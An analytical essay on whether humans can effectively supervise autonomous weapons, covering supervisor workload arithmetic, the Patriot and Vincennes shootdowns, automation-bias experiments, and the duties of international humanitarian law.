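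Interaction time is also hard to measure because most of it is thinking, which an observer cannot see. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how long robots stay active and how many of them one person can keep going, then use the formula to calculate the interaction effort. That is useful for comparing two control screens, but it requires measuring fan-out first. To predict how many weapons a supervisor could handle, an army would have to time people making the actual decisions. It also could not assume that this time stays constant as it adds machines, because each extra machine gives the supervisor more to remember. The Illinois pilots lost time by switching between tasks as well. When tasks came up on both screens at once, they mostly took longer than they would have by finishing one before starting the other.

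Simulator results vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier work in which operators controlled from one to twelve aircraft. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed such studies and stressed that vehicles need more autonomy if one person is to control several. More autonomy can raise fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control, without reducing supervision if it takes over work like steering, but it can also raise fan-out by taking over decisions about what to attack, which leaves less supervision per attack.

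### Twenty requests a minute

Suppose each drone in a swarm of twenty finds one possible target a minute and sends it to the supervisor for a decision. If each decision takes 15 seconds, the swarm creates 300 seconds of work every minute. The supervisor can review four targets in that time, which leaves sixteen unreviewed.

If each attack needs approval, the sixteen drones wait. Unless their requests lapse, the backlog grows by sixteen a minute, and after ten minutes it holds 160 requests, or 40 minutes of work. Most of the targets will have moved by the time anyone looks at them, so the swarm is ineffective. A commander who sees this will be tempted to switch to a veto. The sixteen attacks would then go ahead without review, leaving the swarm effectively unsupervised.

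The supervisor could instead decide faster, but handling all twenty requests in a minute would allow only three seconds for each, much less than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer said he spent on each target Lavender proposed. Alternatively, the army could add supervisors. Five could just keep up if they never paused, and keeping each of them below 70 per cent busy would take eight. With eight, there would be one supervisor for every two or three drones, and the swarm would lose much of its saving in personnel.

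A queue can form even when the supervisor has enough time on average. If each request takes 15 seconds to handle, three drones that each send one request a minute create 45 seconds of work per minute. But if all three requests arrive together, the second waits 15 seconds and the third waits 30. Requests from a swarm are likely to bunch like this, because drones that fly to the same place together tend to find their targets at about the same time.

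Whether such a wait matters depends on how soon the attack will happen. Suppose the three drones each pick a target one kilometre away at the same time and fly towards it at 50 metres a second, arriving in 20 seconds. The supervisor decides on the first after 15 seconds, in time to stop it, but on the second after 30 seconds, which is ten seconds too late. The supervisor can therefore veto only one attack in three, despite having a quarter of each minute free.

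### Half a minute to stop a missile

Alston's argument about speed holds even when there is only one machine to supervise, as missile defence shows. An anti-ship missile flying at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, would reach a ship about 29 seconds after coming over the horizon 25 kilometres away. The crew would have much less than that to decide, because detecting, tracking and intercepting the missile all take time.

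The table below uses illustrative assumptions. The radar and its software take six seconds to detect the missile and establish a reliable track. The crew wants to destroy the missile at least five kilometres from the ship, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Flight time from the horizon to the ship | 29.4 |
| Less the missile's last five kilometres | −5.9 |
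| Less the interceptor's flight | −5.0 |
| Less detection and tracking | −6.0 |
| **Left for judgement and for giving the order** | **12.5** |

In twelve seconds, a crew can press a button and may be able to check a track's speed and heading, but it can't investigate much. The Illinois pilots needed between 17 and 29 seconds, on average, to inspect a target and report what they saw, although their task was different and more visual. If two missiles appear together and the crew considers them one after the other, it has about six seconds for each.

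The 12.5 seconds also leave time for only one attempt. If the ship needs three seconds to see that its first interceptor has missed, it would have time for another only if it launched the first less than four seconds after the missile appeared, before the radar had finished establishing the track. Under these assumptions, a ship could not launch that early even if no person took part in the decision.

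These numbers depend heavily on how far away the missile is detected. If an aircraft overhead detects the same missile at 50 kilometres, the crew gains another 29 seconds and has about 42 in all. A navy that wants its crews to exercise judgement can therefore do more by detecting missiles earlier than by training people to react faster. Most weapons are slower than this missile. A drone approaching from 25 kilometres away at 50 metres a second takes more than eight minutes to arrive.

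Communication delays also reduce the time a supervisor has to act, and they matter most when the supervisor is far from the weapon. If the supervisor's picture of the target is two seconds old and the order takes another two seconds to arrive, a supervisor with 12 seconds has only eight left. Missy Cummings, the lead author of the fan-out study and a former Navy fighter pilot, now studies driverless cars, which also need remote supervisors. According to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), she warns that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could lead to deaths.

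### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence that one person can handle far more machines than these sums suggest comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. The robotics researcher Julie Adams of Oregon State University, with Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker, studied the programme's final field exercise, held at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021. They published the results under the title *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

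A trained commander directed more than a hundred real drones and ground vehicles, using a virtual-reality headset that showed the site and the robots in three dimensions. The commander chose tactics, such as watching a building from all sides, rather than steering the robots. The software assigned robots to each tactic and planned their routes. Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

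The commander also wore sensors that recorded signs of strain, and an algorithm combined five components of workload into a running estimate. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but usually for no more than a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. The test used real robots outdoors, sometimes in difficult weather, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation would provide.

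It shows that one person can usefully command more than a handful of machines. It is still compatible with the fan-out formula, because the commander was in effect attending to a few groups rather than a hundred individuals. An order that takes 15 seconds to give takes no longer when it goes to forty robots instead of one, whereas forty separate orders would take ten minutes.

The study shows much less about supervising attacks. Nobody used live weapons, and printed markers and radio beacons stood in for enemies and other objects of interest. The commander did not have to judge whether each target was a fighter or a civilian, or whether an attack would do too much harm to people nearby. Adams and her colleagues measured how hard the commander was working and whether the missions succeeded, but not how often a commander would notice that one robot in a hundred was about to attack the wrong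 thing, which is the error that concerned Alston. The study also involved very few commanders, all of them specialists. Periods of overload that did not spoil a search could matter a great deal during an attack.

Advocates of larger swarms could reasonably object to counting machines, because a supervisor can sometimes group judgements as well. If twenty drones are all going to attack the same column of tanks, the supervisor may need to examine the column only once, provided that one finding settles all the cases, for instance that every vehicle is a tank and no civilians are near any of them. The swarm in the earlier example overwhelms its supervisor only because it sends twenty separate requests. But if the drones spread out across a town and each finds a different vehicle in a different street, the supervisor has twenty judgements to make, however easily the software lets one person move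 the drones around.

The Ukrainian crews using Swarmer's software could cover a whole swarm with one decision because their drones were attacking together. If each drone had searched for its own target, the same three people would have faced up to eight decisions. The published account omits how long the crews spent on each decision and what they missed, so it is not enough to judge how well they supervised the attacks.

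Alston was therefore right that lethal error may become more likely as one person supervises more weapons, but the number of weapons is a poor measure of the danger. A better measure is the number of separate judgements that come up in a given period, multiplied by the time needed to make each one properly. When the total exceeds the time the supervisors have, some attacks will go ahead without review or will not happen. An army can calculate this before it deploys a weapon, provided it has timed people making realistic decisions about targets, not just directing machines.

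## Why do supervisors who have time to intervene still fail?

A supervisor with enough time for each judgement can still get it wrong. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner that their consoles correctly showed to be climbing. People could have stopped each of these attacks but failed to do so for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

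### What goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A supervisor makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when someone with a veto does not notice that a drone has turned towards a bus. A supervisor makes an error of commission by following the machine even though available evidence contradicts it, as when an officer approves a target despite a photograph that shows a school.

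Attention also fades during a long watch, even in people who do not trust the machine. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that after the 2003 shootdowns, the commanding general at Fort Bliss asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and other air defences, thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant for that long, because watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens is hard mental work.

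In an emergency, the crew must first work out what is going on. People who have handed a task to a machine lose track of events, and Hawley cites considerable evidence that they notice abnormal situations later and take longer to resume control. The interaction time in the fan-out formula is therefore likely to be longest in an emergency.

Even an alert, well-informed supervisor may be unable to check the machine's conclusions. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, and an icon alone doesn't show how the computers reached them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, treats such opacity as a fault of design rather than of operators, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service.

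Reviewers are also under pressure to approve targets, because rejecting one usually means having to justify the delay, while approving it keeps the work moving. Software adds to the pressure by letting fewer people process more targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that US units using the Maven system matched, with only 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. They also point out that if staff trust software more than its accuracy warrants because an army's procedures require it, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures. In a footnote on Lavender, they cite a later press report and write that early accounts of officers having only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that the way Lavender was used instead reflected the levels of confidence that commanders accepted.

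In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony behind several of these problems. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person then gets the hardest cases with the least practice, because the machine does the routine work. Patriot crews fit this description. The Army admitted in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

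### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace. Hawley and his colleagues found early on that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it. The Army's position changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became very confident in the system.

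Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" system, which should have answered Patriot's coded query, had failed. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming for their radar, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to a British inquiry quoted by Ding (2024) in *Machine Failing*. They fired in self-defence, as their orders allowed, and killed the Tornado's two airmen.

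A veto could have worked during that minute, but the crew needed a reason to use it. The Register (2004) reported that the British defence ministry described them as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and lacking equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado. They also had little outside help. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, sometimes with a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters. A crew that doubted the computer would have had to risk their lives to act on that doubt.

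Commanders then tried to give people a second look. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. The second shootdown, in early April, happened under this arrangement:

1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare.
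3. The batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target. There was no ballistic missile, but it found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Keeping the launchers on standby already gave the crew a working veto, which the director removed by accident. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. A person could also have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to justify aborting it and recommended reprimanding the director, but Hawley considered this hindsight. The crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile, and Hawley doubts they knew for certain afterwards what they had hit.

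The Army's Patriot operators "were trained to trust the system's software", according to the Defense Science Board. That training would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly aircraft so outnumbered missiles that even a rare software error could make a large share of alarms false. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles there, while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified one sortie in 20,000 as a missile, it would raise about two false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so 18 per cent of its alarms would be false.

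Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and one of the 2003 investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. He concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Heyns used almost the same phrase for supervisors who cannot exercise their veto.

### The Vincennes, 1988

The crew of the USS Vincennes misreported an aircraft that the ship's systems had measured correctly. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The table gives times in UTC and distances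 in nautical miles.

| Time | What the airliner was doing, according to the data | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Climbing through 900 feet, 47 miles away | Labelled it unidentified, assumed hostile |
| 06:49–06:50 | Approaching, 40 miles away, with an ordinary civilian transponder code | Began radio warnings; an operator picked up a military code once and announced an F-14 fighter |
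| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Told headquarters that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | Reached 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire |
| About 06:53:45 | 15 miles away, still climbing | A petty officer began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 10 miles away, still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | At 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Two missiles hit it |

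All 290 people on board died. The military code had probably come from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield and had to change its range setting by hand to follow the airliner. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The air defence coordinator had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor found no match, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

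The best chance for a veto came in the last 20 seconds. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on a report that the plane was descending without checking it, although the console in front of him showed the altitude rising. He later said he had no reason to doubt the men who told him. The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, had also tracked the airliner and judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

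Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was flying straight at him and ignoring his warnings. If Crowe was right, only positive evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, such as a match in the flight schedule, would have saved it.

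Several people saw a descent that was not there. Medical experts who advised the investigation proposed "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reject evidence that does not fit. Ding puts more weight on information overload and poor displays. Aegis, the ship's combat system, did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes themselves during a battle. It may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have heard about an aircraft that really was descending. Expectation and bad design could easily both have contributed to the mistake.

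Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people reject a machine's correct advice. They write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. According to Crowe's endorsement of the investigation, however, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. The crew misread the machine's measurements rather than overruling it, so the disaster was largely human error with correct data on the screen. The launch also required human approval, rather than going ahead unless someone vetoed it, since nothing left the ship until the captain turned his key.

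### Experiments on human review

Accidents show how supervision fails but not how often, because no one investigates the cases where a supervisor caught the mistake. Experiments can count both failures and catches. In the best-known one, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The other half had only the instruments, and they did better. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reported that the response rate was far lower with the computer than without it.

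A comparison of this kind in *Automation* also found that people with an aid did slightly better when the aid worked properly. An aid can therefore improve ordinary performance while making people worse at handling its failures.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task, a closer match to officers reviewing targets than students in a simulator. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from wing and tail shapes whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People with moderate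 knowledge of AI may therefore be the most inclined to defer to it.

But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, and many of these people had good reason to take advice. In practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 53 per cent correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where careful inspection could reveal the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' model estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for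 cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told it was extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases.

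Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which the researchers count as algorithm aversion. This figure deserves less weight because the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

The results are encouraging for armies, but they do not show that military education caused the difference. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, took the test three years after the public did, and were already much better at recognising the aircraft (77 per cent correct during practice, against 52 per cent). The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it does not show how well a supervisor notices an attack that no alarm has flagged. Participants also had to answer before they saw the machine's answer, whereas an officer who reviews proposed targets usually starts from the proposal.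 Perhaps most importantly, the machine was wrong half the time, which gave participants plenty of reason to stay alert.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors. The reviewer rejects six wrong targets and approves the other 14. If the reviewer also approves every correct target, the share of wrong targets falls from 2 per cent of those proposed to 1.4 per cent of those approved.

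The 30 per cent is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect a low figure when errors are rare. Someone who approves everything unread will be right 98 per cent of the time. A reviewer who handles 50 targets a day will have no wrong ones on more than a third of days, and so learns that checking seldom finds anything. The errors may also be hard to spot, since AI tends to produce plausible false outputs rather than obvious failures. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

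Rejecting targets also looks bad when most targets are correct. Suppose the same reviewer mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the 980 correct targets, which is 49. Only six of the 55 rejections are then justified. A commander who examines the rejections will find that almost nine in ten were mistaken and may press for fewer, although the six justified ones may have saved many lives.

Adding a second reviewer may not help much. If two people each independently caught 30 per cent of errors, together they would catch 51 per cent, so about ten of 20 wrong targets would get through instead of 14. But Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to indicate and to follow its wrong instructions. On the Vincennes, three other people supported the petty officer's report that the aircraft was descending, and Crowe could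 not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

More accurate software can still save lives even if it makes the reviewer careless. If only five targets in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewer catches 10 per cent of them, an average of 4.5 wrong targets get through, far fewer than 14. The gain disappears if the army uses the faster software to propose 10,000 targets, because about 45 wrong ones get through.

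### How far training and experience help

Defenders of human review reply that experienced people with proper training and good displays do better than students in a laboratory. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts working on tasks from their own field, and three others with a similar set-up found only weak evidence of bias. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Officers who know that lives depend on their answer may well check more carefully if they have time.

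In an experiment with crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Such training may therefore help an officer who approves proposed targets more than a supervisor who has only a veto and must notice a problem unprompted. A sense of responsibility may also help, but it is hard to impose. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline-style cockpit crews feel accountable and found no significant effect on performance, though pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

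After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to query the system about its classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. More thorough training might still work, because the Army had not made the courses much longer and still moved people on before they became proficient. But realistic practice is hard to provide. The Vincennes crew had trained with Aegis for a full year, including simulated combat, but had never faced the pressure of a real battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*.

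Better displays could prevent particular errors. After the Vincennes disaster, Crowe recommended looking at a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. This might have exposed the false report of a descent, but it would not have helped the Tornado, because its attackers' screen showed a wrong classification. Alberdi (2009) similarly argues that neither training nor new procedures address every cause of apparent over-reliance on a machine.

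People also make mistakes without automation. The West Point cadets misidentified nearly a quarter of the aircraft in practice rounds that had no time limit and no automated aid. And Patriot's automation did the job the Army wanted it for. According to the Defense Science Board, crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

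After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war. But restoring human control in this way carried a risk, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get approval. Hawley considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

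## Is it lawful to use a weapon that no one can supervise effectively?

Using such a weapon can be lawful in war. No general treaty rule of IHL requires a person to supervise a weapon, so weapons that are too fast, too numerous or too isolated to supervise effectively are not unlawful for that reason alone. The law places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. Having a supervisor who can intervene is one way to meet those duties, and sometimes the only way. Police and border guards work under stricter rules, which would very rarely allow a weapon to shoot someone without a human decision.

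States can require supervision of a weapon by treaty. A 1996 protocol to the CCW, for example, requires armed forces that lay certain anti-personnel mines to fence off the area and have military personnel monitor it. States have not agreed on a comparable rule for autonomous weapons.

### What people must do when they attack

Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States and Israel are not, so a rule in the protocol binds them only if it is also customary law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so its rules on attacks also cover defensive weapons.

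The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct their operations only against military objectives. They may not attack civilians, and they may not use a weapon that they cannot aim at a specific military objective. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. They also may not attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, if they recognise this or should recognise it.

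Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is based on expectations rather than results. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Michael Schmitt (2013) gives the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen. The attack is lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive.

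Article 57 of the protocol adds precautions. It starts with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide upon an attack must then:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from launching the attack if they expect it to cause excessive harm.

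If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. They must also warn civilians before attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.

The most important duty for supervision comes after these planning duties. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The protocol does not specify who must cancel or suspend it. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Jean-François Quéguiner (2006) interprets this as a personal duty of every member of the armed forces who learns something that the planners did not know. He was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) but wrote in a personal capacity.

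Quéguiner illustrates the duty with two incidents from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In one, planners had already attacked what they took for a military convoy when they began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces seldom travelled in such large groups. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles, and called the attack off. In the other, a pilot who had already fired at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods. The planners needed time and a closer look, and the pilot needed a link to the weapon. The operators of a weapon that no one can supervise effectively lack at least one of these.

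### Must a person make these judgements?

Lawyers disagree about whether the duties in Article 57 require human judgement. Eric Talbot Jensen argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that they do not. In his view, the rules require an analysis, which a machine may carry out if it can do so as well as a person. He also points out that the person who releases a weapon often knows little about the target. In an example he takes from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, an F-16 pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot has not checked the intelligence and relies on the staff who approved the target and on the aircraft's computers.

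The ICRC takes the opposite view, that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make context-specific judgements. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain agreed with the United States at the 2025 CCW talks that IHL does not itself require human control, but called such control essential for complying with it.

Jensen agrees that a state may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot apply the required precautions, so this disagreement matters less than it first appears. If the software cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier, someone must either make that judgement or keep the weapon away from buses. The F-16 example also supports both sides, because the pilot cannot see the target but other people have examined it for that particular attack. When an autonomous weapon finds its own target after launch, perhaps nobody has examined that target.

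### Which duties bind states outside the protocol

Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, considers nearly all of these duties customary.

| Duty | Article of the protocol | Does it bind non-parties such as the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51 and 52 | Yes |
| Treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt | 50 | Yes, on the general view |
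| Proportionality | 51 and 57 | Yes |
| Precautions, including the duty to cancel or suspend | 57 | Yes |
| Legal review of new weapons | 36 | Yes, according to Schmitt; Human Rights Watch noted disagreement |
| Legal review of new methods of warfare | 36 | No consensus |

The United States has moved closer to the protocol's position on cases of doubt. In 2023, the US Department of Defense updated its law of war manual to describe a legal duty to presume that the law protects people and objects from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The department also added a section on the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

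### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider the weapon's intended use and do not have to imagine every possible misuse.

A weapon can therefore pass legal review even if using it in some places would be unlawful. Schmitt's example is the inaccurate Scud missile, which Iraq fired during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq could lawfully have used it against troops in open desert, but firing it at cities was unlawful. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may pass review if the state intends to use it only where there are no civilians, and if its range, its programming or a time limit will keep it there. A weapon designed to attack fighters in cities is unlawful everywhere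 if it cannot tell them from civilians.

Schmitt thinks that reviewers generally cannot judge proportionality or precautions, because these depend on the circumstances of each attack. Jensen thinks that the ability to cancel an attack is at least partly a matter of design, which reviewers should examine and test. Jensen's approach is more useful for supervision, because a reviewer can find out whether anyone would be able to cancel a future attack without knowing whether it will need to be cancelled. The review should check this because a commander cannot add a missing radio link on the day of the attack.

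The number of weapons assigned to each supervisor may go entirely unreviewed. That number is a matter of tactics, which the law calls a method of warfare, and Schmitt says that states outside the protocol are arguably bound to review only the weapon itself in light of its envisaged use. Such a state might therefore approve a drone on the basis that one person will supervise it, and later assign that person twenty of them without another review. But Schmitt thinks that any significant modification of a weapon requires a new review, and software that lets one crew run eight drones instead of three could count as such a modification.

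Human Rights Watch wanted reviewers to apply the Martens clause as well. Under this clause, which dates from 1899, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. Schmitt replies that treaties now cover weapons so thoroughly that the clause will almost never decide a case. The International Court of Justice has called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, which suggests a larger role than Schmitt allows. Even so, it is a weak basis for declaring a whole class of weapons unlawful while states openly disagree about what humanity and conscience require.

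### Deciding everything before launch

If commanders can meet all their duties before they launch a weapon, the law does not require anyone to supervise it afterwards. Schmitt made most of this argument in a 2013 article replying to *Losing Humanity*.

Schmitt points out that people decide where, when and against what kinds of target a weapon will operate. If they send it against tanks in a remote desert, or against warships far from shipping routes, it will not hit civilians even if it cannot recognise them. Where civilians are present, the weapon needs some ability to identify them, and people must program how much doubt will stop it from attacking. They might also set a maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target, such as a single tank. He says this limit should be very conservative, though the software could raise it somewhat if it found many tanks together or a tank heading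 for the front.

None of this would work perfectly, but the law requires only reasonable conduct, and Schmitt cites the Vincennes as evidence that human involvement does not eliminate mistakes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction and ignore how armed forces develop and deploy these weapons.

In Schmitt's view, commanders must first use a reconnaissance drone to establish where the enemy is, when that is feasible. They also may not use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. He adds that an autonomous weapon with better sensors might harm fewer bystanders than a crewed aircraft, in which case a ban would put civilians at greater risk.

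The main difficulty is that circumstances change after launch. The protocol lists the duty to cancel an attack separately from the duties of planners, and this duty would add very little if good planning were always enough. Schmitt himself includes it among the duties that apply fully to autonomous weapons, although his discussion of precautions focuses mostly on verifying targets and choosing weapons. Quéguiner describes a tank driver ordered to fire at a bridge who sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter under it. The driver must at least suspend the attack until the civilians can leave or until superiors confirm the order in light of what the driver has seen. Quéguiner concludes that instructions given before an attack are never final.

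Surrender raises the same problem, because nobody can know before launch which enemy soldiers will surrender. If the drones in Ukraine's reported "Terminator" test attacked everything they saw, as their maker said, they would have killed any soldier who raised his hands. Choosing a different search area could have prevented this only if the area held no people.

Deciding everything in advance therefore works best when little can change, such as when a weapon acts within seconds, in an empty area, against objects that are always military. The ICRC (2026) reports that armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons in roughly this way, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where there were no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC also warns that armed forces are loosening these limits.

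Much also depends on what counts as one attack. Quéguiner accepts that armed forces may judge proportionality across a coordinated operation, such as destroying every bridge over a river, because destroying one bridge might achieve little. A commander could argue that a swarm's whole mission is also a single attack and needs only one assessment before launch. That argument is plausible if twenty drones are attacking one column of tanks, but much less so if they scatter across a town, because the protocol forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. Supervision has a similar practical limit, since one judgement can cover many drones only if they share a target.

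### When nobody can cancel the attack

On a more cautious view, the duty to cancel continues after launch but applies only when cancelling is feasible. Jensen notes that nobody can recall a shell once a field gun has fired it. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who say this has been true of weapons since the first person threw a rock in anger. Armies have used such weapons for centuries, and hardly anyone thinks the duty to cancel made them all unlawful.

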